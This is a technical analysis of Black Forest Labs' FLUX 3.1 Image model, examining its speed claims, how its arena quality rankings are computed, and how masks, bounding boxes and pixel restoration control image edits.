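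These shortcuts change the picture. NVIDIA measured how much with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to score how different two images look, with 0 for identical images. Caching nearly halved the base model's time and scored only 0.033. Quantized attention saved much less time and scored 0.086 on the base model and 0.151 on the distilled one. A high score can come from a slightly different arrangement of the same scene, so it doesn't necessarily mean a worse picture. The distilled model's higher score could still be a sign of lower quality, because a model with 16 steps has fewer chances to correct an error than one with 50.

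Eight GPUs gave the largest speedup but used the most GPU time per picture. They cut the distilled model's time from 2.73 s on one GPU to 1.08 s, but raised the total GPU time from 2.73 to 8.6 GPU-seconds. A company that sells pictures cheaply in bulk would rather have each GPU work on a different picture. It would split one picture across GPUs only when a customer is waiting for it or it is so large that one GPU takes too long.

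The eight-GPU test also shows that speeding up the sampling can shorten the run only so much. The distilled model's sampling became 4.44 times faster, but the whole run became only 2.5 times faster. These figures imply that about 0.6 s of the run did not speed up, and the base model's figures imply nearly the same. Text encoding and decoding probably account for most of this fixed time, which took up more than half of the final 1.08 s run.

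BFL worked with NVIDIA on low-precision versions of Klein, so it probably uses some of these techniques for FLUX 3.1 Image too, though it hasn't said which.

### Sixteen times the pixels, five times the wait

FLUX 3.1 Image takes only 4.8 times as long to generate a 16 MP picture as a 1 MP picture, which is surprisingly little for 16 times as many pixels. The number of tokens should also grow 16-fold, and so should the work of most layers of the transformer, which handle tokens one at a time. Attention compares pairs of tokens, and the number of pairs rises 256-fold, from 17 million to 4.3 billion.

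The simplest account splits the latency into a fixed part a and a part that grows in proportion to the number of megapixels N:

T = a + b·N

Fitting a straight line to the two fast-mode generation times gives b = (13.0 − 2.7)/15 ≈ 0.69 s per megapixel and a fixed time a ≈ 2.0 s. If this line holds, about three quarters of the wait for a 1 MP picture does not depend on its size, and a 4 MP picture would take 4.8 s. However, a straight line fits any two points, so the fit is no evidence that the time grows linearly with size.

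A proportional cost also leaves out the steeper growth of attention. Klein's times on the B200 allow a rough estimate of how much that matters. For generation, the base model makes 84 more passes than the distilled one and takes 11.99 s longer, so one pass takes about 0.14 s. The same subtraction for editing gives 0.39 s per pass, or 2.7 times as much. A reference image of the same size doubles the number of image tokens, which would double the work of most layers and quadruple the work of attention. An increase of 2.7 therefore means that attention took about 37% of a pass at 4 MP. (This assumes one full-size reference and no difference between the runs other than guidance and the number of steps.)

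Extrapolating from there suggests that a pass at 16 MP would take about 47 times as long as one at 1 MP. If the network in FLUX 3.1 Image scales the same way, the two published times give a different split.

| Assumption | Fixed part | Part that grows, at 1 MP | Prediction for 4 MP |
| - | - | - | - |
| Time grows in proportion to pixels | 2.0 s | 0.7 s | 4.8 s |
| Network scales like Klein's | 2.5 s | 0.2 s | 3.7 s |

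The second row shows that the total can rise only 4.8-fold even when attention grows as steeply as theory says, provided the network's share at 1 MP is tiny. BFL's chart of speed by resolution also covers 4 MP, which neither calculation uses, so the time there is a good test. A time near 4.8 s would favor the straight line, and one near 3.7 s would favor the curve.

Both accounts need further explanation to be plausible. In the second, the network finishes a 1 MP picture in 0.2 s. The distilled Klein takes 0.55 s on a GB300, including encoding and decoding, so a larger model would need fewer than 16 steps, several GPUs or both. In the first, 0.7 s at 1 MP is easier to achieve, but something must limit the time spent on attention at 16 MP. Sparse attention could do this, since larger pictures have more pairs of distant tokens to skip. BFL could also assign more GPUs to larger pictures. The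 model might use coarser tokens at high resolution, or run the early steps on a small version of the picture and enlarge it for the last few. BFL describes Klein's 4K generation as "native", which makes starting with a smaller picture less likely in this model family. BFL has confirmed none of these explanations.

In fast mode, an edit takes about 1.5 times as long as generation at 1 MP. At 16 MP it takes at most 1.6 times as long, because no time in BFL's range exceeds 20.5 s. This small change is surprising. The ratio should rise with size as the fixed costs matter less, and on Klein, editing took 2.8 times as long as generation on the B200. Perhaps BFL tested large edits with smaller input pictures, or the model shrinks its references before using them. Or it may process the reference tokens once and reuse the results at every step, which would be natural because the reference doesn't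 change during sampling.

The same figures are weak evidence of how the two modes differ. Quality mode adds 0.5 s at 1 MP for both generation and editing. If it simply ran many more steps, the extra time should grow at least in proportion to the number of pixels, reaching 8 s or more at 16 MP. The times at 16 MP differ by at most 7.5 s, so part of the extra time at 1 MP may be independent of image size, such as time spent on more thorough prompt rewriting. But BFL rounds its times to a tenth of a second, so the difference between 7.5 s and 8 s is too small to be conclusive. Quality mode may still run more steps if BFL gives it more or faster GPUs, which would also help explain why it costs twice as much.

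### Who timed the models

Latency comparisons depend heavily on where the time is measured. In its October comparison, Black Forest Labs timed Klein on its own servers but timed rival models from the client, the computer that sends the request. The rivals' times therefore included network time and polling, which means repeatedly checking whether the image is ready. If a client checks once a second, polling adds about half a second on average. A caption on the same page says Klein's API latency also includes network time, which is hard to reconcile with measuring it on the server.

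The comparison also depends on which version of a model is timed. In October, BFL used the Medium version of Krea 2 for its comparison and mentioned in the text that the Large version took 31.1 s.

Artificial Analysis, the company that benchmarks AI models and supplies the quality scores in the December charts, also measures speed. Its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* applies the same procedure to all providers. A program on a Google Cloud server in the central United States requests one picture every two hours, with a new prompt each time so that no provider can return a stored picture. It times each request until the picture has finished downloading. If a provider requires polling, the program checks every 100 milliseconds whether the picture is ready. The published figure is the median of the past three days, usually about 36 measurements.

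Those speed tests cover only text-to-image generation at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so the editing times and the 16 MP times in BFL's announcement must come from another source, most likely BFL itself. The 2.7 s and 3.2 s for generation at 1 MP could come from either BFL or Artificial Analysis, which sometimes tests models before their release.

If BFL again timed FLUX 3.1 Image on its own servers and its rivals from the client, the charts favor BFL, though not by much at 1 MP, because timing from the client adds well under a second with a good connection and frequent polling. At 16 MP the download becomes noticeable. An image of that size holds 48 MB of raw color data, and even if compression reduces the file to 20 MB, it takes 1.6 s to download at 100 megabits per second.

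Customers may also see longer times than Artificial Analysis does because it switches off watermarks and safety checks in its tests where the provider allows it, and doesn't count the time a provider takes to start up an idle model.

### Whether it is the fastest

BFL's charts show FLUX 3.1 Image generating and editing faster than "every frontier model shown". For the leading models of OpenAI and Google, outside tests support this by a margin that no choice of clock could explain. Meow Apps (2026), which makes plugins for the website software WordPress, gave nine OpenAI and Google models the same four prompts in December and timed them from its own computer, download included. These are some of the results:

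| Model | Seconds per image |
| - | - |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9 |
| GPT Image 2.6 Flare | 9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 15 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 18 |
| GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst | 49 |

GPT Image 2.6, which OpenAI released in November, comes in a fast version called Flare and a slower one called Sunburst. In Meow Apps' test, Nano Banana 2.1, the rival that BFL names in its announcement, took more than five times as long as BFL says FLUX 3.1 Image takes in quality mode. The test used only four prompts, with one attempt at each, and didn't include any FLUX model. Three of the prompts required a lot of lettering, and Meow Apps ran the OpenAI models at their high quality setting, so simpler requests may well take less time. But even the fastest current model in the table would have to become three times as fast to match FLUX 3.1 Image.

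Smaller gaps are less reliable, because reported times for the same model can differ by a factor of about three. For Nano Banana 2, *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* lists 4 to 6 s per image, and Meow Apps measured about 9 s. IMG.LY's *nano banana 2* reports a median of 13.2 s over 111 images requested through fal, a company that hosts other firms' models.

That uncertainty matters most for Nano Banana 2 Lite, Google's small and cheap image model of June 2026. Its documentation page, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite image*, lists "sub-2 second end-to-end latency", which would beat FLUX 3.1 Image. But Google's *Start building with Nano Banana 2 Lite and Gemini Omni Flash* gives 4 s for text-to-image generation, which would be too slow to beat it. The 4 s is probably closer to what a developer would see, because the documentation also describes the latency below 2 s as something the model is "targeting".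 In either case, the model is limited to 1K pictures, so it can't compete with FLUX 3.1 Image at larger sizes.

BFL's own older models may be faster too. In its API documentation, BFL claims "sub-second inference" for FLUX.2 [klein] 9B. "Inference" usually means the time on the GPU, so that figure may leave out the queue and the network. IMG.LY, which sells image-editing software to developers, measured a latency of roughly two seconds for FLUX.2 through a hosted API, and rated its quality just below the most expensive models. The new model takes 2.7 s, but IMG.LY and BFL measured under different conditions, so the 0.7 s difference is weak evidence that FLUX.2 is faster. IMG.LY's result does show that a good image model could already produce an image in two to three seconds before December.

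With dedicated hardware, large models can be quicker still. Baseten, a company that runs AI models for its customers, reports 0.98 s for FLUX.2 [dev] on a B200 with 4-bit numbers, which is 5.4 times as fast as its unoptimized baseline on the older H100 GPU. Baseten also reports 0.87 s for Alibaba's Qwen-Image. These are a vendor's figures for its own service and don't measure how long a customer of a shared API would wait. Artificial Analysis excludes dedicated deployments from its speed tests, so the top model in its ranking may be slower than others running on dedicated GPUs.

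Whether any of these models counts against BFL's claim depends on what "frontier" means. In October BFL used the word more precisely, for the speed–quality frontier. A model is on that frontier if no other model is both faster and better. The frontier can include fast models of modest quality as well as slow, excellent ones, so Nano Banana 2 Lite or FLUX.2 [klein] could be on it and also be faster than FLUX 3.1 Image. BFL's claim makes sense only if a frontier model must also meet a minimum level of quality that excludes every faster model but includes FLUX 3.1 Image.

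## How its image quality was ranked

Black Forest Labs cites quality ratings for FLUX 3.1 Image from Artificial Analysis, which asks people to vote between two pictures without telling them which model made each. According to Faisal, the model ranks seventh there for text-to-image generation and eighth for image editing. The ratings matter more than the ranks, because a rank doesn't show how much better one model is than the next.

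### From votes to a rating

The voting system is called the Image Arena. It began as a public site, and its first leaderboard drew on more than 45,000 votes, according to Hugging Face's *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena*. Artificial Analysis now uses evaluators it has screened in advance. A comparison goes like this:

1. A prompt writer describes a picture and tags the prompt with one of ten use cases, such as advertising or game art, and one of nine capabilities, such as lettering or human anatomy. The arena draws equally on every combination.
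2. Each model makes one picture from the prompt at its default settings, usually at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. In the editing arena, it also gets a picture to change.
3. An evaluator sees the results from two models side by side, in random order and without names. Short hints point out what the prompt is meant to test.
4. After a minimum viewing time, the evaluator chooses the picture they prefer.
5. A program fits one rating per model to all of the votes.

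The last step uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into a scale. If one model leads another by d points, its expected share of the votes between them is

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 91 points, 10^(−91/400) is 0.592, so P = 1/1.592, or about 63%. A lead of zero gives 50%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The program searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable.

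The program can compare two models that were never matched directly. Suppose A gets 76% of the votes against C, a lead of 200 points, and B gets 64% against C, a lead of 100. A should then lead B by 100 points and get 64% of the votes against B. This works well if quality is a single scale, but less well if A is better at lettering and B at portraits. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) describes a test by the stock-image company Everypixel in which OpenAI's GPT Image 2 ranked above real photographs overall but had no statistically clear advantage over them in direct comparisons.

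The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so the scale needs a fixed point. Artificial Analysis sets the rating of BFL's older FLUX.2 [dev] to 1,000 on both of its leaderboards. A model rated 1,100 is therefore expected to win 64% of the votes when compared with FLUX.2 [dev].

### Seventh and eighth place

Faisal doesn't say which mode of FLUX 3.1 Image the two rankings refer to. Other launch coverage ranks quality mode seventh and fast mode eighth, both for text-to-image generation. The two accounts can both be right if the better of the two modes also ranked eighth for editing. In that case, fast mode ranks only one place below quality mode for text-to-image generation, but the rankings don't show how large the gap is.

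BFL's text and Faisal's article give ranks without the ratings, margins of error or vote counts behind them. The leaderboards from late September 2026, before FLUX 3 Image and FLUX 3.1 Image came out, are the best guide to what those ranks mean. The table shows the top eight from Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* and *Image Editing Leaderboard* at that time, with 95% margins of error.

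| Place | Text-to-image | Rating | Editing | Rating |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| 1 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 1,195 ± 9 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 1,181 ± 8 |
| 2 | GPT Image 2.5 Flare | 1,189 ± 9 | GPT Image 2.5 Flare | 1,162 ± 8 |
| 3 | GPT Image 2 | 1,171 ± 9 | MAI-Image-2.6 | 1,135 ± 8 |
| 4 | Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1,153 ± 11 | MAI-Image-2.6-Flash | 1,125 ± 8 |
| 5 | MAI-Image-2.6 | 1,148 ± 10 | GPT Image 2 | 1,122 ± 8 |
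| 6 | Nano Banana 2 | 1,124 ± 8 | Muse Image | 1,117 ± 8 |
| 7 | Muse Image | 1,112 ± 10 | MAI-Image-2.5 | 1,113 ± 8 |
| 8 | MAI-Image-2.6-Flash | 1,105 ± 9 | Nano Banana 2 | 1,108 ± 8 |

The MAI models come from Microsoft, Muse Image from Meta, and Grok Imagine from SpaceXAI. Each text-to-image rating in the table is based on 5,735 to 17,890 votes, and each editing rating on 10,529 to 18,107.

In September the leader was 83 points ahead of seventh place in text-to-image generation and 73 ahead of eighth place in editing. With those leads, it would win 62% and 60% of the votes in direct comparisons, so a model in FLUX 3.1's position would win about four in ten against it. The leader also ran at its "max" quality setting, which customers who want faster results might not choose.

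These figures are only a rough guide to December. Several strong models, including GPT Image 2.6, came out after September, and each one that enters near the top pushes the models below it down a place. Seventh place therefore probably required more than September's 1,112 points by December, unless some of the older leaders had left the board.

BFL also says that FLUX 3.1 Image has "better quality than almost every other model". That is true by a simple count, since the text-to-image board had 165 entries in September and the editing board had 79. But many of those entries are years old. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, was still in last place with 455 points. A buyer choosing among current models would have a much shorter list, which would include all of the half dozen or so models ranked above FLUX 3.1 Image.

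### What a rise of 14 places is worth

BFL says that the new model "moves up 14 places from FLUX 3 Image" in third-party Elo rankings, but doesn't name the leaderboard or the mode in that sentence. A 14-place climb can mean very different things depending on the starting rank, as the September ratings show.

| Climb | Text-to-image | Expected share of votes | Editing | Expected share of votes |
| - | - | - | - | - |
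| 15th to 1st | 116 points | 66% | 94 points | 63% |
| 21st to 7th | 84 points | 62% | 46 points | 57% |
| 22nd to 8th | 78 points | 61% | 43 points | 56% |
| 35th to 21st | 17 points | 52% | 52 points | 57% |

If FLUX 3.1 Image ranks seventh for text-to-image generation, its predecessor presumably ranked 21st. In September, 84 points separated those ranks, far more than the margins of error. For editing, a climb from 22nd to eighth represented about half as many points, still more than the margins. The improvement is therefore very likely real on both leaderboards, but evaluators would still prefer the older model's picture in roughly four out of ten comparisons.

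Part of the gain in editing may come from BFL's October update to FLUX 3 Image. If FLUX 3 Image's rating still included votes on pictures from its launch version, the gain would include the update's improvements as well as those new in FLUX 3.1 Image.

FLUX 3.1 Image is still a large improvement for the company. BFL's best text-to-image model on the September board was FLUX.2 [flex], in 22nd place with 1,027 points. Its best model for editing was the small FLUX.2 [klein] 9B, in 35th place with 1,015 points, 20 ahead of the far more expensive FLUX.2 [max].

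### The lead over Nano Banana 2.1

BFL says that FLUX 3.1 Image scores above Nano Banana 2.1 but doesn't say by how much, and the lead could be very small. In September, the models in seventh to 13th place were within 18 points of one another on the text-to-image board and within 14 points on the editing board. If FLUX 3.1 Image and Nano Banana 2.1 are both in a group that close, evaluators would prefer BFL's picture at most 53% of the time.

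Artificial Analysis gives each model a range of plausible places as well as a rank. On the overall leaderboard, the range comes from simulations of the full ranking. In September, the seventh-place text-to-image model had a range of seventh to 10th, and the eighth-place editing model had a range of seventh to 12th. A difference of one or two places between FLUX 3.1 Image and Google's model would be well within such ranges.

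Two models with overlapping margins can still be ranked apart. Each margin measures uncertainty in a model's distance from FLUX.2 [dev], so all the models share some of that uncertainty, and it cancels out when two of them are compared. On the September text-to-image board, the margins of Nano Banana 2 and Muse Image overlapped, but the simulations put Nano Banana 2 alone in sixth place. The company warns that its margins may be slightly too narrow because the calculation treats every vote as independent, even when several come from the same evaluator or concern the same prompt.

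Nano Banana 2.1 is a respectable rival to beat, but not the leader. Arena (2026), a separate company that runs its own voting site, ranked it sixth for editing with several input images on 16 November, with 1,432 points. GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst led it by 95 points, GPT Image 2.5 Flare by 43 and Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.7 by 26. Krea 3 Ultra was one point behind it. No BFL model was in the top 15, though FLUX 3.1 Image was not out yet.

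Nano Banana 2.1 was also 60 points above Nano Banana 2 on that board. If Nano Banana 2.1 is at least as good as Nano Banana 2 at text-to-image generation too, and FLUX 3.1 Image beats Nano Banana 2.1 at it, then FLUX 3.1 Image would have scored at least 1,124 on the September scale. GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst would then lead FLUX 3.1 Image by at most 71 points, which corresponds to winning at most 60% of the votes between the two.

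Arena's points can't be compared directly with Artificial Analysis's, because the tasks, the voters and some of the model settings differ. GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst led Nano Banana 2 by 155 points on Arena's multi-image board, which implies 71% of the votes, but by only 73 on Artificial Analysis's editing board, which implies 60%.

### What the evaluators never see

Many of the features BFL advertises most heavily have no effect on these ratings. Evaluators in the Image Arena see pictures of about 1 MP, so a model's rating doesn't suffer if its details deteriorate at 16 MP. Each editing prompt combines one source picture with one written instruction, so the ratings don't cover editing with masks or bounding boxes. Artificial Analysis plans a separate benchmark for new pictures based on reference images, so there is no rating yet to support BFL's claim that the model stays consistent across several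 references.

A model's performance on a single edit is also weak evidence of how it will handle a series. BFL's announcement includes a picture of a villa that gains an inflatable flamingo in the pool, then loungers on the lawn, and so on. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of leaving the rest of the picture intact in each edit. The chance that nothing else has changed after ten edits is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For a model that succeeds 99% of the time, it is about 90%, but an evaluator who judges one edit at a time would barely notice the difference between the two models.

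A model's rating also depends on the mix of prompts. Artificial Analysis spreads its editing prompts evenly over seven kinds of edit, only one of which is specifically about changing people while keeping them recognizable. *Understanding Generative AI Capabilities in Everyday Image Editing Tasks* (2026) found a different mix in 82,976 requests that people posted to Reddit's PhotoshopRequest community between 2013 and early 2025. People were the subject of 53.5% of the requests, and 14% included more than one image. A model that is weak on faces would disappoint these users more than its arena rating suggests. The even mix may better suit an online shop that edits pictures of shoes.

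Each month the arena flags prompts for removal if the higher-rated model wins on them no more often than chance would predict. Removing these prompts makes efficient use of votes, because they do little to separate the models. But the remaining prompts probably exaggerate the gap a customer would notice in ordinary work, where all of the top models can handle many of the requests. The rule may also slightly protect the existing order, because a prompt can be flagged when a low-rated model does as well on it as higher-rated ones.

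The arena also rates models by category, which addresses the complaint that one number hides a model's particular strengths. Category ratings can differ from the overall rating, though sometimes only slightly. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports that the model gained 91 points over its predecessor for lettering on Arena's board and 79 points overall, which correspond to winning 63% and 61% of the votes against that predecessor. A lettering score for each mode would be especially useful for FLUX 3.1 Image, since BFL recommends quality mode for typography.

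### How much depends on the voters

Some models' rankings on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* changed a lot after it switched from public votes to a recruited panel. The public voted in the June 2026 edition, but by September the ratings came mainly from people recruited through Prolific, a service that finds participants for studies.

| Model | Place in June | Place in September |
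| - | - | - |
| GPT Image 2 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 2 | 9 |
| HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 | 3 | 28 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image (agentic) | 5 | 48 |

New releases explain some of the movement, including all of GPT Image 2's. They can't explain why HiDream-O1-Image-1.5, which was level with GPT Image 1.5 in June, was 85 points behind it in September. Its expected share of the votes in a head-to-head comparison with GPT Image 1.5 fell from 50% to 38%. New releases also can't explain why NVIDIA's Cosmos3 went from 25 points behind Nano Banana 2 to 131 behind.

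The change of voters is the most obvious explanation, although the prompts also change every month and the company has revised its statistical method. The recruited panel is probably the better judge, since the company checks each evaluator, requires a minimum viewing time and gives hints about what to look for. But a model can clearly gain or lose dozens of places when different people vote on different prompts. That is far more than the margins of error allow for, because they cover chance in the votes and don't account for differences in taste between panels.

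### Tests with right answers

Some editing requests have a correct result, and a vote for the nicer picture can miss it. Willison (2025) recommends a set of editing tasks compiled by Shaun Pedicini, one of which is to remove all the brown pieces of candy from a glass bowl. Only Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit managed it. That model ranked 67th of 79 on the September 2026 editing board, with 918 points, while Google's first Nano Banana, released in the same month as Qwen-Image-Edit, had 986. A model with a low overall rating can still be the best choice for a particular edit, though a single task is weak evidence about anything else.

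Automatic tests can check many more pictures than people can. Damien Henry built one, ImageBench.ai, because he considers arena votes "great for a vibe check" but unhelpful to practitioners who want to see why one model suits a task better. It scores models separately on lettering, spatial reasoning, truthfulness and three other categories. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models judge each picture, and human evaluations supplement their judgments.

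An automatic judge is useful only if its judgments match people's. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, matched those of human voters only 49% of the time across image generation, image editing and video generation. Newer models should do better, but a developer would still want to compare a judge's scores with human opinions before relying on them. Using Alibaba's Qwen models as judges is also awkward when the test includes one of Alibaba's own image models.

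All these methods tend to agree on which models are bad. HKU Business School's *AI Image Generation Evaluation Results Released* criticizes rankings such as Artificial Analysis's as prone to bias, but DeepSeek's Janus-Pro, which ranked 164th of 165 on the September text-to-image board, also did poorly in the school's own evaluation.

Thirteen production professionals took part in the Everypixel test. Rebules reports that people stop agreeing on which picture is better once the obvious failures are gone, which makes good models harder to rank. The test's recommendations depend on the job and include FLUX.2 [klein] for exploring ideas quickly and FLUX.2 [pro] for detailed finishing, although neither model ranked higher than 40th on the September text-to-image board.

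## How masks, boxes and reference images control an edit

An ordinary photo editor manipulates pixel values directly, as BFL's paper *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) describes, and leaves the pixels outside the user's selection unchanged. A generative model redraws the whole picture, so a request to change one object can alter everything else too. If a user asks for one red chair in a room of blue ones, the other chairs usually look the same, but only because the network copied them well. Even a perfect copy in latent space would differ slightly in its pixels, because the autoencoder loses some detail when it compresses a picture.

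In *Critical Inconsistency*, a post on Google's forum, a developer describes asking Nano Banana Pro to replace only the background behind a hot tub. Each time, the model slightly altered the tub as well. This happened only through the API, and the same model gave perfect results in Google's web interface, so the software around a model may matter as much as the network. This is one user's account of a rival model, and it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

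BFL's release notes describe related faults in its own products. In 2026 it replaced its virtual try-on tool, which puts a garment on a photographed person, with a version it called "markedly better" at keeping the person's face. The October update to FLUX 3 Image stopped the model from cropping the input in some edits. Both changes came before the release of FLUX 3.1 Image.

Small changes also build up when each edit starts from the result of the last. If every edit makes a white wall one level redder, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the wall is ten levels redder after ten edits, which is noticeable next to the original. Repeated use of the same encoder and decoder could easily produce a consistent bias like this. Random errors with a typical size of one level would partly cancel, leaving a typical error of about √10, or three levels, after ten edits.

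A user can limit the build-up by making fewer passes. FLUX 3 Image can recolor, replace, move, resize or remove several elements in one request, so someone who already knows all ten changes doesn't need ten edits.

### Putting the original pixels back

The surest way to protect the rest of a picture is to discard most of what the model drew. After the model finishes, a program combines the new picture with the original, pixel by pixel:

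output = M × new + (1 − M) × original

M is the mask's value at that pixel. Where M is 1, the output comes from the new picture, and where M is 0, it comes from the original. Values in between blend the two. The table applies the formula to a photograph of pale blue seats in which the user wants one yellow seat. The three numbers in each cell are made-up amounts of red, green and blue.

| Pixel | M | Original | New picture | Output |
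| - | - | - | - | - |
| Neighboring seat | 0 | 170, 198, 216 | 167, 199, 212 | 170, 198, 216 |
| Edge of the chosen seat | 0.5 | 168, 196, 214 | 250, 214, 20 | 209, 205, 117 |
| Middle of the chosen seat | 1 | 168, 196, 214 | 250, 214, 20 | 250, 214, 20 |

The model changed pixel values in the neighboring seat by up to four levels, and the formula removed this error completely. If a program applies the formula after every edit, a pixel that no mask covers is unchanged after ten edits.

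Black Forest Labs' API for FLUX 3 Image Klein includes "pixel restoration", which preserves the unedited parts of a picture exactly. The company lists it as a feature of the API, not of the downloadable model, so it is probably a separate program that runs after the network. People who run the downloaded model may have to blend the edited area into the original picture themselves.

BFL doesn't explain how pixel restoration finds the unedited parts when the user supplies only a written instruction. It might compare the original and edited pictures and restore every pixel that changed by less than some threshold. A threshold of eight levels would restore the neighboring seat in the table and keep the yellow one. It would also erase a faint yellow glow on the next armrest that changed those pixels by only six levels.

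Black Forest Labs promises that with FLUX 3.1 Image, everything outside a mask "stays intact", but the announcement doesn't mention pixel restoration. The new model very likely uses a step like Klein's for masked edits, because that would be the easiest way to keep the promise and BFL already had one running seven weeks earlier. The sample pictures can't confirm this because BFL's website compresses them, so they would differ slightly from the originals even if the model's output matched perfectly outside the mask.

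Saving an image as a JPEG, the most common format for photographs, can also undo pixel restoration, because each save slightly changes pixel values. The sample request for an older masking tool in Black Forest Labs' *Generate an image with FLUX.1 Fill [pro] using an input image* specifies JPEG output. A customer who needs identical pixels should request a lossless format such as PNG if the API offers one.

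The output also has to be the same size as the input. FLUX 3 Image returns a picture of about 1 MP by default. Since October, developers have been able to set `resolution` to `match_input` to keep the size of the first input picture, up to 4 MP. A 12 MP phone photograph would still shrink, and every pixel in it would change. The limit for FLUX 3.1 Image may be higher, since BFL lists editing times for 16 MP pictures.

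### Turning one seat yellow

The main new control in FLUX 3.1 Image is the painted mask. In one of BFL's examples, the user supplies a photograph of rows of pale blue auditorium seats, brushes over one seat in the upper right, and writes "Make the seat bright yellow." Only that seat changes in the result.

BFL published the photograph, the mask, the instruction and the result, but not what happens in between. Standard techniques for inpainting, which means redrawing a marked part of a picture, add three operations to the usual route from noise to pixels:

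1. Before sampling, the program works out which tokens the mask covers. In a photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a seat 70 pixels wide and 60 high would touch between 20 and 30 of the 4,096 tokens.
2. Before each sampling step, the program overwrites the tokens outside the mask with the original picture's tokens, mixed with the amount of noise that belongs to that step. The network therefore draws the seat with the real surroundings in view.
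3. After decoding, the program blends the result with the original photograph using the formula above.

The blending is necessary because a token is 16 pixels across, which is too coarse to follow the seat's outline. A token on the edge of the seat also contains part of the neighboring seat.

The mask also makes the instruction much simpler. Without one, "the seat" could mean any seat in the room, so the user would have to write something like "the fourth seat from the right in the second row", and the model would have to count correctly.

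To recolor the seat but keep its shape and shading, the network needs the original seat as input as well as its surroundings. If the seat were cut out of the photograph, the model would have to generate a new one. Filling a gap this way is fine for removing an object but not for recoloring one. FLUX 3.1 Image presumably receives the whole photograph as a reference.

In BFL's other mask example, a person looking at misty mountains wears a gray beanie and a mustard corduroy jacket, which the model replaces with an orange beanie and a black waterproof jacket. The instruction ends by asking for clothes that match "the misty overcast mountain light". This is sensible because even a well-drawn jacket would look pasted in if it had studio lighting.

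BFL didn't name the API field for masks in its announcement. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Fill* describes an older tool that takes a black-and-white mask alongside the photograph, repaints the white areas and preserves the black ones. The developer can also send a single file with the areas to repaint made transparent. FLUX 3.1 Image may follow the same convention, but a developer should check before processing a whole catalog, because a reversed mask would preserve the product and repaint everything else.

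### Seams, shadows and outlines

Restoring the original pixels can itself cause visible errors in any model that uses this method.

A seam appears when the new picture and the original don't match at the edge of the mask. Suppose the model brightens the whole room, raising a wall's brightness from 180 to 186. After blending, the wall inside the mask is six levels brighter than the wall outside, with a sharp line between them. Softening the mask over 12 pixels spreads the change to half a level per pixel, which is practically invisible. Softening doesn't help if the model has moved something. If a floorboard shifts by three pixels, the blend shows two faint floorboards side by side.

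Shadows and reflections are harder because they sometimes fall far from the object being edited. A bright yellow seat should cast a little yellow light on its neighbors. If a user removes a person but masks only the body, the person's shadow stays on the ground. The inflatable flamingo in BFL's villa pool should be reflected in the water and perhaps in the glass wall behind it, but a tight mask around the flamingo would prevent both reflections. The user can mask the reflections too, but has to predict where they will fall.

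Outlines cause trouble when the new object has a different shape. A mask over a slim jacket leaves no room for a bulky one, so the model has to draw a tighter jacket or cut it off at the mask's edge. Replacing a bulky jacket with a slim one is easier, but the model has to fill in the strip of mountain the old jacket was hiding.

Hair and fur are hard to mask because their edges mix with the background. If the mask is too tight, strands of the old object remain around the new one. FLUX Erase, BFL's tool for removing objects, has an optional setting that expands the mask for "cleaner results on soft-edged subjects", which suggests that BFL ran into this problem.

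Some edits should change every pixel, so a mask can't be used to restore parts of the original. If the instruction is "Make it a foggy morning", the model has to keep the buildings in place by copying them accurately.

### Placing objects with boxes

A bounding box is quicker to specify than a mask, and it also works for creating a new picture. The user gives each element a rectangle and a description, and the model draws the element there. In an edit, boxes can mark what to change and where to move it.

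According to BFL's October notes, developers using FLUX 3 Image add a list of boxes to the end of the prompt in JSON, a structured text format. There is no separate field for the boxes. CodeReport Global's *FLUX 3 Image API* (2026) gives the details. Klein uses the same format, so FLUX 3.1 Image probably does too, though BFL may have added fields for the new features. The table shows the main fields for FLUX 3 Image.

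| Field | What it contains |
| - | - |
| `prompt` | The instruction, followed by the list of boxes |
| `images` | Up to ten pictures to edit or use as references |
| `id` | A name for one element, which the instruction can refer to |
| `bbox` | The element's rectangle |
| `desc` | A description of the element |
| `from` | The picture that an existing element comes from |
| `src_bbox`, `tgt_bbox` | Where the element is now, and where it should go |

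The last five go inside the list of boxes. All coordinates run from 0 to 1,000, whatever the size of the picture. In CodeReport Global's example, a product poster has a coral card in the upper right, with its left, top, right and bottom edges at 650, 80, 940 and 300. In a picture of 1,600 by 900 pixels, the card would stretch from pixel 1,040 to 1,504 across and from 72 to 270 down.

This system makes it easy to get shapes wrong. The poster's laptop has a box of 640 by 640 units, but in the same 1,600 by 900 picture that box is 1,024 pixels wide and 576 high. The units also become coarse in large pictures. In BFL's 4,736-pixel-wide sample, one unit is almost five pixels wide, so boxes alone can't line up two objects to the exact pixel.

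A model has to learn in training what box coordinates mean. *BBQ-to-Image* (2026) describes a flow-based model that takes box coordinates and color values directly as numbers. Software first turns the user's request into a structured description, and the model then draws the image from it. The paper reports that objects in the finished images align closely with their boxes. BFL hasn't said whether it trains its models in the same way, but a list of boxes at the end of a prompt is the same kind of structured description.

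Because the boxes are part of the prompt, they are closer to a strong request than to a fixed boundary. Nothing in the sampling process itself stops an object from extending past its rectangle. The API is also less able to catch mistakes in the boxes. According to CodeReport Global, the API rejects requests with unknown fields, so a misspelled `images` causes an error, but a misspelled `bbox` inside the prompt may reach the model as odd text.

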